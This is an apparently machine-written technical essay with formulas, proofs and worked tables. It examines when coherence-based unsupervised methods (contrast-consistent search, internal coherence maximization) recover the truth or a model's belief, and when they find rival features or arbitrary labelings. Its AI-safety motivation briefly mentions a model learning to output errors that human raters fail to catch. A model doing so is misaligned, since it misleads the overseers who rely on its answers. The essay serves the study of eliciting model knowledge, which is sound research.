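# When does the most coherent labeling coincide with the truth? Formal conditions, proofs and counterexamples

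## What it would mean for coherence to single out the truth

A labeling assigns one label, such as true or false, to every item in a set. People usually get one by having someone who knows the answers label at least part of the set, then training a classifier on those labels. Since 2022, several groups have tried to find labelings without such trusted labels. They search for the labeling whose labels fit together best according to numbers computed from a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. The score that such a search maximizes is called a coherence objective. It rates a whole labeling at once and uses no trusted labels.

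The motivation for studying coherence comes from AI safety. Human checkers catch only the errors they can see, so a model that learns from their ratings may come to output the errors they miss, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) warned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A score that doesn't use ratings avoids this problem, but it has no obvious connection with the truth. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define coherence as a function of a labeling, and separately define accuracy as the share of items on which the labeling agrees with the ground truth. A set of $n$ statements has $2^n$ labelings, only one of which is the truth, so we need a reason to expect that one to have the highest coherence score.

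Three statements will do for seeing how the two main objectives work:

- A: 7 + 5 = 12
- B: 7 + 5 = 13
- C: 9 + 4 = 13

The true labeling is true, false, true.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, uses a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes while it processes a text, rather than the model's answers. CCS runs the model on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two versions, $x^+$ and $x^-$, form a contrast pair. Exactly one of them is right, but we can write the pair without knowing which.

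A probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as its input, then maps each version to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the activation vector after subtracting the average "Yes" vector from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" vector from the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply pick up on the last word. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ and $b$ are the parameters to learn. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

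$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \underbrace{\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also makes this term zero but is useless, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless one of the two numbers is close to zero. After training, the answer to a question is "Yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ exceeds 0.5.

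Here are five probes for the three statements. Each cell gives $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$.

| Probe | A | B | C | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always low | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
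| Always high | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The confidence term is not enough on its own either, because the "always low" probe scores well on it while calling both versions of every question false. The full loss is also slightly biased toward low outputs. A probe that must output a constant $k$ has loss $(2k-1)^2 + k^2$, which is lowest at $k = 0.4$ rather than 0.5. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) removes this bias by making the confidence term small for outputs near one as well as near zero.

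The confidence term was added to rule out the all-0.5 solution, but it may contribute more to accuracy than the consistency term, which encodes the logic. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) dropped the confidence term and instead blocked the all-0.5 solution by fixing the length of $\theta$ and removing directions in which the data do not vary. On a dataset of comparisons, accuracy fell from 100% to 59%, whereas it stayed at 100% when they dropped only the consistency term. Across the five datasets in this test, dropping the confidence term reduced accuracy more than dropping the consistency term. Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that the confidence term pulls $\theta$ toward the directions along which activations vary most, and that the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair often lies along those directions.

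One should also not read the probe's outputs as probabilities. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that, of two probes on the same model and dataset, the more confident one had an accuracy of 0.523 and the less confident one 0.978.

### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization, or ICM, comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It needs no probe, because it uses the model's own predictions. Put every labeled item but one into the prompt, each claim followed by the word "True" or "False", and ask for the probability that the model gives to the label of the item left out. Do this for each item in turn and add up the logarithms. The sum is the mutual predictability of the labeling $D$:

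$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

The other ingredient is a count of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$. For questions with several candidate answers, the rule is that two different answers cannot both be True. For comparisons, "X is better than Y" and "Y is better than X" cannot both be True. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

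where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Computing it for the three statements requires a model's probabilities. The ones below are invented but plausible. The contradiction count for "all True" is 2 because the sum runs over ordered pairs, which counts the contradiction between A and B twice.

| Labels of A, B, C | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | $U$ at $\alpha = 1$ | $U$ at $\alpha = 50$ |
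|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.32 | −15.8 |
| all True | 0.95 | −0.15 | 2 | −2.15 | −9.7 |
| all False | 0.95 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −7.7 |
| False, True, False | 0.40 | −2.75 | 0 | −2.75 | −137.4 |

On mutual predictability alone, the two constant labelings score higher than the true labeling. The invented numbers reflect a general tendency of language models to continue patterns. After a long run of claims that all end in "True", a model will give "True" a high probability for the next one, almost regardless of the claim's content. Since a sum of log-probabilities can't exceed zero, a constant labeling that pushes every probability toward one scores close to the maximum, even though it carries no information about any item.

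The contradiction count is meant to prevent giving every statement the same label. At $\alpha = 1$ it rules out "all True" but not "all False", because the rule forbids labeling both statements in a pair True but allows labeling both False. Requiring exactly one statement of each pair to be True rules out "all False" as well. Wen and colleagues treat reversed comparisons this way in their worked example.

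At $\alpha = 50$, their starting value, even "all True" scores higher than the truth, because the clash lowers the score by only 2 points and a total gain of 0.04 in log-probability is enough to offset that. More data of the same kind would not change this tradeoff, since both terms grow with the number of items. This is consistent with their report that maximizing $U$ alone left many contradictions. Their algorithm therefore repairs contradictions directly. When two labels clash, it compares the consistent ways of labeling that pair and picks the one with the highest score.

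The consistency check matters more for some tasks than others. Without it, the search almost always collapsed to a single label on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses to rank by helpfulness and harmlessness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the collapse was rare and results got only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues conclude that the mutual predictability term produces their results and that the consistency check mainly keeps the search from collapsing.

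Mutual predictability differs from the joint probability of a labeling, and Qiu and colleagues compare the two. If each label is predicted from only the labels *before* it, the log-probabilities add up to the joint log-probability, provided the model's predictions obey the chain rule of probability. Mutual predictability instead scores each label given *all* the others, and that sum generally differs from the joint log-probability. Suppose a model is certain that three labels agree but considers True and False equally likely. "All True" then has probability one half, a log-probability of −1 bit. Yet each label is certain given the other two, so mutual predictability is zero, its maximum. The same holds for "all False", because mutual predictability penalizes departures from a pattern but not the choice of pattern.

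### Four claims

"Coherence singles out the truth" can mean several things. Here $t$ is the true labeling and $\bar t$ is the labeling with every label reversed.

1. Optimality: no labeling scores higher than $t$.
2. Uniqueness up to a swap: $t$ has the top score, and no other labeling reaches it except possibly $\bar t$.
3. Uniqueness: $t$ alone has the top score.
4. Recovery: the procedure that people actually run returns $t$, or something close to it.

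Optimality alone is nearly worthless, because a score that gives every labeling the same value satisfies it. CCS is uncomfortably close to that case, since Farquhar and colleagues proved that any labeling can reach the optimal loss. ICM can fail to satisfy even optimality, as the invented numbers above show.

Ideally, a proof would establish uniqueness, but with a thousand items, strict uniqueness should not be required. Proving that the best-scoring labeling agrees with $t$ on 95% of items would still be a good result.

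Recovery is the claim that matters in practice, and it neither follows from the truth being the unique optimum nor requires it. A search can miss a unique optimum, and it can find the truth even when other labelings score equally well, if something in the procedure favors the truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that optimal probes exist for arbitrary labelings, but they leave open which probe training will reach and whether a linear probe can express them all.

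The accuracy of CCS can depend heavily on where training starts. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b activations from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. With activations taken at the answer word, accuracy was 99% or higher from every start on three datasets. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. We can't tell from these accuracies whether training got stuck or whether several quite different labelings fit the loss about equally well. Burns and colleagues train ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which helps if training gets stuck but not if different labelings have about the same loss.

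An exact search is infeasible for ICM because a thousand items have about $10^{301}$ labelings. Wen and colleagues instead use a procedure modeled on simulated annealing. It starts with random labels on a few items (typically eight), picks another item, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability given the others, repairs contradictions, and keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the run proceeds. Starting with random labels on *every* item often trapped the search in a bad region, so the search path affects the result. Qiu and colleagues prove that their sampling method converges in the limit of infinitely many steps, but they state that they do not guarantee finding the global maximum in a reasonable time.

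### The label swap

The truthful and reversed probes in the CCS table have exactly the same loss. The same is true of any probe and its reversal, because exchanging $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ in every pair leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. For a linear probe whose outputs add up to one, this exchange is the same as flipping the signs of $\theta$ and $b$. CCS sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true, so the most one can prove about its loss is uniqueness up to a swap. Burns and colleagues try both ways of labeling the groups and report the higher accuracy, so no reported score can fall below 50%.

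Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, gives an exact version for a related method. Take pairs of sentences of which one is true and one false, subtract the activations of one from those of the other, $d_i = s_i(h_i^A - h_i^B)$, and look for the direction along which these differences are largest. The sign $s_i = \pm 1$ records which sentence is the true one. But the direction depends only on $\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$, where each sign gets multiplied by itself and disappears. Someone could scramble all the labels within pairs and the method would return the same axis. What remains to be settled is one bit for the whole dataset, and in Vicidomini's method that bit comes from labels. (His pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", also need an author who knows the facts. Yes/No pairs don't.)

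In principle, logic could supply the missing bit, which is which of the probe's two groups contains the true sentences. If the probe puts A and B in different groups, one of them is false, so "A and B" is false, and the group containing "A and B" is the false one. Burns and colleagues describe this method in an appendix. It works because reversing all the labels makes "and" behave like "or". It requires the model to represent the truth of compound sentences in the same way as that of simple ones.

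ICM can distinguish a labeling from its flipped version because its labels are the words "True" and "False", and the model has learned from its training text how people use them. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims, including "honesty is more harmless than lying" and the reverse. Flipping all four labels of the sensible answer creates no contradiction. The flipped version scores lower only because the model finds it less likely that someone would call "honesty is more harmless than lying" False. That preference seems fairly robust. When they started the search with only wrong labels, on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, performance dropped moderately but did not collapse. So for ICM, full uniqueness is at least worth trying to prove.

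### Truth and what the model believes

So far $t$ has stood for the truth about the world. But both methods compute their scores from a model and have no access to the world, so at best they can recover something the model already contains. We can call this the model's belief. Farquhar and colleagues accept a minimal sense of the word, in which it refers to whatever in the weights makes the model's predictions so consistently right.

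The natural target for CCS is the model's belief, as represented in its activations. Burns and colleagues state that, for this to work, the model must be able to evaluate a statement and must actually do so while it processes the text. Their rough ceiling on accuracy is 83.7%, the average across their models and datasets for a probe trained *with* the true labels on the same kind of activations. Most of the remaining errors cannot be corrected by any method that draws a single line through those activations. CCS might also find someone else's opinions instead, because a record of what other people think helps a model predict text, and a character's opinions can be just as consistent under negation as the model's own belief.

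ICM targets the concept named in its prompt, as expressed in the model's predictions. Wen and colleagues tested this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no reason to associate the sun with a better poem, and ICM did no better than chance. People still have to choose the concept, and Wen and colleagues say in their blog post on the method, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that it still needs a task description written by humans.

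Suppose every book in the training data gives the wrong date for some battle. The model represents the wrong date as true, so a flawless CCS probe and ICM both label it true, and neither method can do better. Suppose instead that the model has learned the right date from a few good sources, but the text it produces mostly repeats the popular wrong one. CCS could still find the right date if the activations encode it. ICM could find it only if the other labels in the prompt marked similar popular errors False, and this made the correct answer the more likely continuation.

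## The case that few features inside a model are as consistent as truth

CCS looks for a direction in a model's activations along which the two halves of a contrast pair get opposite scores. Many properties of a text could have opposite values in the two halves, so the search might not end at truth. Burns and colleagues give a reason to expect that it will, which is that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a language model are likely to share. A feature here is any property of the text that the activations encode, such as its language, tone or truth.

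A model trained to predict text does better if it tracks whether the text is true, because an author who has answered five questions correctly will probably answer the sixth correctly too. Networks also tend to store useful features simply, often as a single direction in activation space, and if they store truth that way, a linear probe can read it. Finally, most features, such as topic, language and style, are the same in both halves of a pair, whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". The few features that reverse might include the model's own belief and its estimate of what people believe. If the list is that short, a handful of trusted labels could be enough to tell which is which.

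Each step of this argument is plausible, but none is proven. There may be many reversing features, since a model that can imitate many kinds of author may track the opinions of each. The argument also depends heavily on the model storing truth simply, because Farquhar and colleagues' theorems show that consistency alone excludes no labeling. And if truth occupies one strong direction, a probe trained on a few labels should find it too. Success without labels would then be stronger evidence about how models store truth than about the power of consistency.

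### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models released from 2019 to 2021, using ten datasets that ranged from the sentiment of product reviews to common-sense reasoning. For the baseline, they asked the model directly and took the answer it gave the higher probability, after shifting the cutoff so that each answer came out half the time. The baseline averaged 67.2% accuracy and CCS 71.2%, leaving out one model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a probe trained with labels. It did worse than the baseline on one of the five remaining models, and its scores were helped by using whichever of its two orientations was more accurate on the test questions.

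A four-point gain is modest, but other tests suggest that CCS was not just recovering the answer the model was about to output. One test used DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanked-out words, on Amazon reviews. With no blanks to fill and the answer placed in the middle of the prompt, the model's outputs should carry little information about the answer. Their accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 93.7% for CCS. Probes also transferred between tasks. A probe trained on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. This would be surprising if every dataset had its own unrelated direction.

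Another test put absurd answers in front of each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the other models were hardly affected and correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format, rather than the errors, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy.

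CCS also often needed only a few unlabeled pairs, and sometimes only one, though accuracy rose with more pairs and results varied a lot between datasets. For this test, they trained on the prompt that had the highest accuracy when they asked the model directly, which takes labels to find. They concluded that truth is a salient feature, meaning that models represent it strongly and simply enough for an unsupervised method to find it first.

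Their second reason for this conclusion was that a standard method, principal component analysis (PCA), does nearly as well as CCS. PCA takes the difference between the two activation vectors of each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. Sorting pairs by which side of zero they fall on along this direction gave 70.1% accuracy, about 98% of the accuracy of CCS, without any loss function about probabilities. So most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs, which are built to differ in little besides truth.

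### When the largest feature is the truth

To turn the argument into a theorem, we have to specify how the activations encode truth. A model with two features is enough to show which assumptions matter. Let $d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ be the difference for pair $i$, and suppose that

$$d_i = a\,t_i\,u + b\,s_i\,v + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i$ is $+1$ if the true answer is "Yes" and $-1$ if it is "No". The other feature, $s_i$, is also $\pm 1$ and might represent which answer most people would give. The vectors $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the positive numbers $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the model represents each feature. For now, $t$ and $s$ are independent, and each is $+1$ with probability $1/2$. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ is independent of both and has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction.

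PCA picks the unit vector $w$ that maximizes

$$\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot d) = a^2 (w\cdot u)^2 + b^2 (w \cdot v)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Since $(w\cdot u)^2 + (w\cdot v)^2$ cannot exceed one, this variance is at most $\max(a^2, b^2) + \sigma^2$. If $a > b$, only $\pm u$ reaches the maximum. If $b > a$, only $\pm v$ does, and if $a = b$, every direction in the plane of $u$ and $v$ does. The top principal component is therefore the truth direction exactly when $a > b$.

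Take $a = 1$ and Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. With $b = 0.8$, PCA returns $u$ and classifies 98% of pairs correctly. With $b = 1.2$, the variance is 1.25 along $u$ and 1.69 along $v$, so PCA returns $v$. It then sorts the pairs by $s$, which carries no information about $t$, so its accuracy on truth is 50%. The encoding of truth has not changed, and a probe trained with labels would still get at least 98%. More data would not help, because when $b > 1$ it makes PCA more likely to return $v$. With unlimited data, accuracy drops abruptly from 98% at $b = 0.99$ to 50% at $b = 1.01$.

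The same model accounts for the success with tiny samples. Suppose we know the means and have just one pair, $d_1$. Projecting a new pair onto it gives

$$d_1 \cdot d_2 = a^2\, t_1 t_2 + b^2\, s_1 s_2 + \text{noise}$$

If $a > b$ and the noise is small, the sign of this number shows whether the two pairs have the same answer, so one pair is enough. The finding that CCS sometimes works with a single pair is therefore consistent with truth being the largest feature in those datasets, but it does not show that truth will be the largest feature in other datasets.

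The choice between $u$ and $v$ depended only on size, because both features reverse perfectly within every pair and so are equally consistent logically. With several competitors, truth must be larger than all of them to be chosen. If $m$ other features reverse and we have no reason to expect any particular feature to be largest, truth is largest with probability $1/(m+1)$. That is 50% with one competitor and 25% with three, so it matters whether such features are few. Constructing the pairs carefully can lower $m$ but can't guarantee that it is zero, because two sentences that differ in truth always differ in some other respect too.

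### Correlated features and unbalanced answers

Truth and popular opinion are not independent on most subjects. Let $\rho$ be the average of $t_i s_i$, so that the two features agree on a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the pairs. The variance then has an extra term, $2\rho ab\,(w\cdot u)(w \cdot v)$, and the top component is a mixture of the two directions. Its angle $\theta$ from $u$ satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\rho a b}{a^2 - b^2}$$

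with $\theta$ below 45° if $a$ is larger and above 45° if $b$ is. The following table gives the resulting accuracies for $a = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, with the orientation chosen so that the classifier does at least as well as chance.

| Size of other feature, $b$ | Correlation, $\rho$ | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy where $t$ and $s$ disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 94% | 79% |
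| 1.2 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 80% | 21% |

Correlation lowers accuracy slightly when truth is the larger feature and raises it a lot when truth is the smaller one. The last row is worrying because the method reaches 80% accuracy while mostly following the other feature, and it is wrong on four out of five pairs where the two features disagree. If the other feature is popular opinion, those pairs are the common misconceptions. Someone who saw only the 80% might conclude that the method had found a noisy version of truth. An average accuracy of 71% across datasets therefore has several quite different possible explanations, and telling them apart requires looking at the pairs where the features disagree.

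Unbalanced answers cause a different problem. CCS and PCA both start by subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" vectors. In the two-feature model, this replaces $t_i$ by $t_i - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $t$, and reduces the variance along $u$ from $a^2$ to $a^2(1-\mu^2)$. A feature with the same value in every pair, such as which version ends in the word "Yes", has $\mu = \pm 1$ and disappears, as intended. But a truth feature that is nearly constant also loses most of its variance. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.8$ and a balanced $s$, truth is the larger feature as long as fewer than 80% of the right answers are "Yes". Above 80%, PCA returns $s$ instead.

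The subtraction would lower accuracy even for a method given the right direction. If 90% of the answers are "Yes", the subtraction leaves the "Yes" pairs only 0.2 from the cutoff at zero and the "No" pairs 1.8 from it. With $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy drops to 69%, below the 90% achieved by always answering "Yes".

Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in every dataset, which requires knowing the labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* makes this objection, reports that imbalance in the training data can stop CCS from finding the truth direction, and therefore questions whether the method is truly unsupervised. Someone with a set of questions that nobody can answer couldn't balance it, because they wouldn't know how many of the answers are "Yes".

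### Why CCS also favors the larger feature

A linear CCS probe classifies in the same way as PCA, so these problems apply to it too, even though its loss uses probabilities and negation while PCA only measures variance. The CCS decision rule reduces to answering "Yes" when $p(x^+) > p(x^-)$. Both probabilities come from the same increasing function of $\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x) + b_0$, where $b_0$ is the probe's offset, so the offset cancels and the answer is "Yes" exactly when $\theta \cdot d > 0$. The two methods can therefore differ only in the direction they use.

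To see which direction CCS chooses, let the two halves of each pair have activations $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$, without noise, and set the offset to zero. Write $\theta = r w$, where $r$ is the size of the probe and $w$ its direction. The two outputs now add up to one for every $w$, so the consistency term is zero for truth, for the other feature and for any mixture. Only the confidence term is left. For a single pair it equals

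$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{m_i}}\right)^2, \qquad m_i = \frac{r\,|w \cdot d_i|}{2}$$

This function is convex and decreases in $m_i$, so its average over the pairs is at least its value at the average $m_i$. Across the four equally common combinations of $t$ and $s$, the average of $|w\cdot d_i|$ is the larger of $a|w\cdot u|$ and $b|w \cdot v|$, which is at most the larger of $a$ and $b$. Therefore, no direction has a lower loss than the direction of the larger feature, and CCS has the same optimum as PCA for a probe of fixed size.

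With $a = 1$, $b = 1.2$ and $r = 4$, the loss is 0.014 along the truth direction and 0.007 along the other. Both losses approach zero as $r$ grows, so the difference between them would vanish for a probe of unlimited size. Real probes start with length one and train for a limited time (1,000 passes over the data in the original experiments), so $r$ stays finite and the loss remains lower along the other direction.

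Unlike in PCA, the truth direction has a lower loss than all the directions near it, even when $b$ is larger, because the average of $|w \cdot d_i|$ starts to fall as soon as $w$ turns away from $u$. Training that starts close to the truth direction can therefore end there. But the original procedure runs CCS ten times and keeps the run with the lowest loss, so it discards the truth direction if any run ends at the other feature, which has a lower loss.

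### Where the two methods come apart

The two-feature model leaves out a kind of feature on which CCS does better than PCA. As Schouten and Bloem note, crediting Belrose and colleagues, the quantity that PCA maximizes splits into parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(w\cdot(x^+ - x^-)\big) = \operatorname{Var}(w\cdot x^+) + \operatorname{Var}(w \cdot x^-) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(w\cdot x^+, w\cdot x^-)$$

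where $x^+$ and $x^-$ now stand for the activations of the two versions. The variances play the role of the confidence term, since they are large when scores lie far from zero. The covariance plays the role of the consistency term, since it is negative when the two halves get opposite scores. But PCA only looks at the total. Suppose some feature has variance 1 in each half and varies independently between them. Its difference has variance 2. A truth feature that equals $+0.6$ in one half and $-0.6$ in the other has a difference with variance 1.44, so PCA ranks it lower even though it is perfectly consistent and its rival isn't consistent at all. The consistency term of CCS penalizes the rival.

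This seems to happen in practice. Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on Llama-2-7b, using activations at the period that ends each statement. On three of their nine datasets, the top principal component was close to chance even though CCS did well:

| Dataset | Top component | CCS, median of 30 starts | Best of the first five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 92% | 94% (fourth) |
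| Cities | 51% | 98% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 92% (second) |

Their explanation is that PCA probably found a direction with high overall variance. So PCA does nearly as well as CCS on the 2022 averages, but not for every dataset and position in the text. On these three datasets, CCS found truth even though it was not the largest feature of the differences. This is the best evidence in this comparison that consistency itself helps to find truth.

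Schouten and Bloem argue that a direction should count as consistent only relative to how much the activations vary along it. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* had taken a similar approach, using a loss built from the sums and differences of the two halves, and reports that one setting gives a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS. Schouten and Bloem instead solve for the directions in a single calculation, ranked by how strongly the two halves oppose each other. This method needs no random start and gave 93% to 99% on the three datasets above.

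Their ranking removes rivals that vary independently between the halves, but not rivals that truly reverse. COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, has a rival that reverses. Each question gives an event and asks which of two options is the more likely cause or effect. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", the options are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The two options often differ in how pleasant they are as well as in which is right. The top direction classified the answers about as well as guessing, and when Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme scores, it appeared to separate unpleasant options from pleasant ones. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

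That is the case $b > a$ in a real model, although the top direction was identified by inspecting a small number of examples. The results of CCS roughly matched the two-feature model. At the answer word, its median accuracy was 55%, but the best of 30 starts reached 68%, as one would expect if truth were a local optimum but not the global one.

Their calculation could also let a user detect, without labels, that a dataset contains several reversing features before trusting CCS. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the halves oppose each other along it. For the Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue is clearly larger than the rest. For COPA the second stands out as well, and for SNLI the eigenvalues are more spread out. In their tests, CCS was less reliable on the datasets with spread-out eigenvalues. But a single large eigenvalue shows only that one feature dominates,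 and that feature could be popular opinion just as well as truth.

### Theorems that do not need truth to be the largest feature

PCA uses only variances, so it can find truth only if truth is large. Other methods use more information from the data, and some have uniqueness theorems with no size condition. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give a common framework for such results. They treat concepts as hidden random variables that generate the activations, and ask when the distribution of the activations determines the concepts. A class of models is identifiable "up to" some set of changes if any two models in it that produce the same distribution of activations differ only by one of those changes.

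The closest match to the two-feature model is independent component analysis, a technique for separating a mixture into statistically independent sources. Squires and Ravikumar prove a version adapted from a 1994 theorem by Comon. They assume that the activations are a linear function of the concepts and that different concept values always give different activations. They also assume that the concepts are independent and have variance one, and that at most one of them is Gaussian. The distribution of the activations then determines the concepts up to order and sign. The sizes $a$ and $b$ are part of the linear function, so they can take any nonzero values, and $u$ and $v$ need not be at right angles.

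Their theorem covers continuous concepts, whereas $t$ and $s$ take only two values, but we can check the two-feature model directly. Leave out the noise, rescale both features to variance one and consider a mixture $y = t\cos\alpha + s\sin\alpha$. Its variance is one whatever the angle. Its fourth moment is

$$\mathbb{E}[y^4] = 1 + 4\cos^2\!\alpha\,\sin^2\!\alpha$$

which is smallest when $y$ is $\pm t$ or $\pm s$ alone. Searching for directions with the smallest fourth moment would therefore recover both features separately, even with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.2$. The information was in the data all along, and PCA ignored it. If the features were Gaussian, every mixture would have the same fourth moment, and indeed the same distribution. That is why the theorem has to exclude Gaussian concepts, which the data determine only up to a rotation.

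The theorem assumes that truth and popular opinion are independent, so it doesn't apply if they are correlated at all. PCA still worked reasonably well at a correlation of 0.5, as long as truth was the larger feature. It is hard to think of a natural set of questions on which what is true and what people believe are independent.

Squires and Ravikumar also cover sparse dictionaries, which describe each activation vector as a combination of at most $k$ directions out of a much longer list. If any $2k$ directions in the list are linearly independent, the theorem determines the concepts up to order and scale, even when the concepts are not independent of one another. This is the theory closest to sparse autoencoders, networks that many researchers use to break activations into readable features. But the theorem also assumes that every choice of $k$ concepts occurs in the data. A set of contrast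 pairs violates this assumption because every pair has a true half, so the truth concept is never absent.

All these theorems also assume that the exact distribution of the activations is known, and they do not establish whether training finds the solution. Squires and Ravikumar point out that, in practice, the same sparse autoencoder can extract very different concepts from the same data when it starts from different random seeds. The usual sparse autoencoders do not enforce the condition on the $2k$ directions, so the theorem does not cover them anyway.

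Where the assumptions do hold, the result is an unordered list of unnamed concepts. Replacing $t$ by $-t$ also satisfies the assumptions, so the labels "true" and "false" can still be swapped. Picking out truth from a list of a thousand concepts, and deciding which end of it is "true", takes about 11 bits of information that the theorems do not provide.

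## The case that consistency fits any labeling

In the two-feature model, only one labeling competed with the true one, but according to two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues, every possible labeling does so under the CCS loss.

### The two theorems

Take any binary feature of the questions, meaning a function $h$ that gives each question $q_i$ the value 0 or 1. It could be the right answer, the wrong answer, whether the question begins with "What", or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by

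$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

Theorem 1 states that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and that its answer to each question is $h(q_i)$. To prove it, put the two outputs into the loss:

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

The second term is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. Neither term can be negative, so a total of zero is optimal. The averaged prediction is $\frac{1}{2}[h + 1 - (1-h)] = h$, as claimed.

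All $2^n$ labelings of $n$ questions therefore have zero loss, because the loss has a separate term for each question that compares only the two versions of that question. It does not connect the labels of different questions, as constraints richer than negation might. The consistency term does penalize calling a claim and its negation both true, but giving each question a single answer, "Yes" or "No", already avoids that.

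Because of the sigmoid, real probes can approach a loss of zero but never reach it. Theorem 2 covers these probes. For any probe $p$, let $f_p(q_i)$ be its answer to question $i$, which is 1 if the averaged prediction $\tilde p$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For any labeling $g$, let a new probe keep the outputs of $p$ on questions where $f_p$ and $g$ agree, and replace both outputs with one minus their values where they disagree. By the theorem, the new probe has the same loss as $p$, and its answers are $g$.

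We only need to check the pairs that changed. The averaged prediction becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - p^+) + 1 - (1 - p^-)\right] = 1 - \tilde p$$

so the answer flips. The consistency term becomes $[1 - p^+ - p^-]^2$, which is what it was before.

The confidence term causes trouble because of its bias toward low outputs. Flipping turns outputs near one into outputs near zero, so it can change the loss. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for their corrected term:

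$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-\}^2$$

Flipping exchanges $p^+$ with $1-p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^-$. The four numbers inside the minimum stay the same, and so does the loss, which completes the proof. Here is what happens to a pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.2:

| | Outputs | Consistency | Original confidence | Original loss | Corrected confidence | Corrected loss |
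|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Each output flipped | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Outputs exchanged | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

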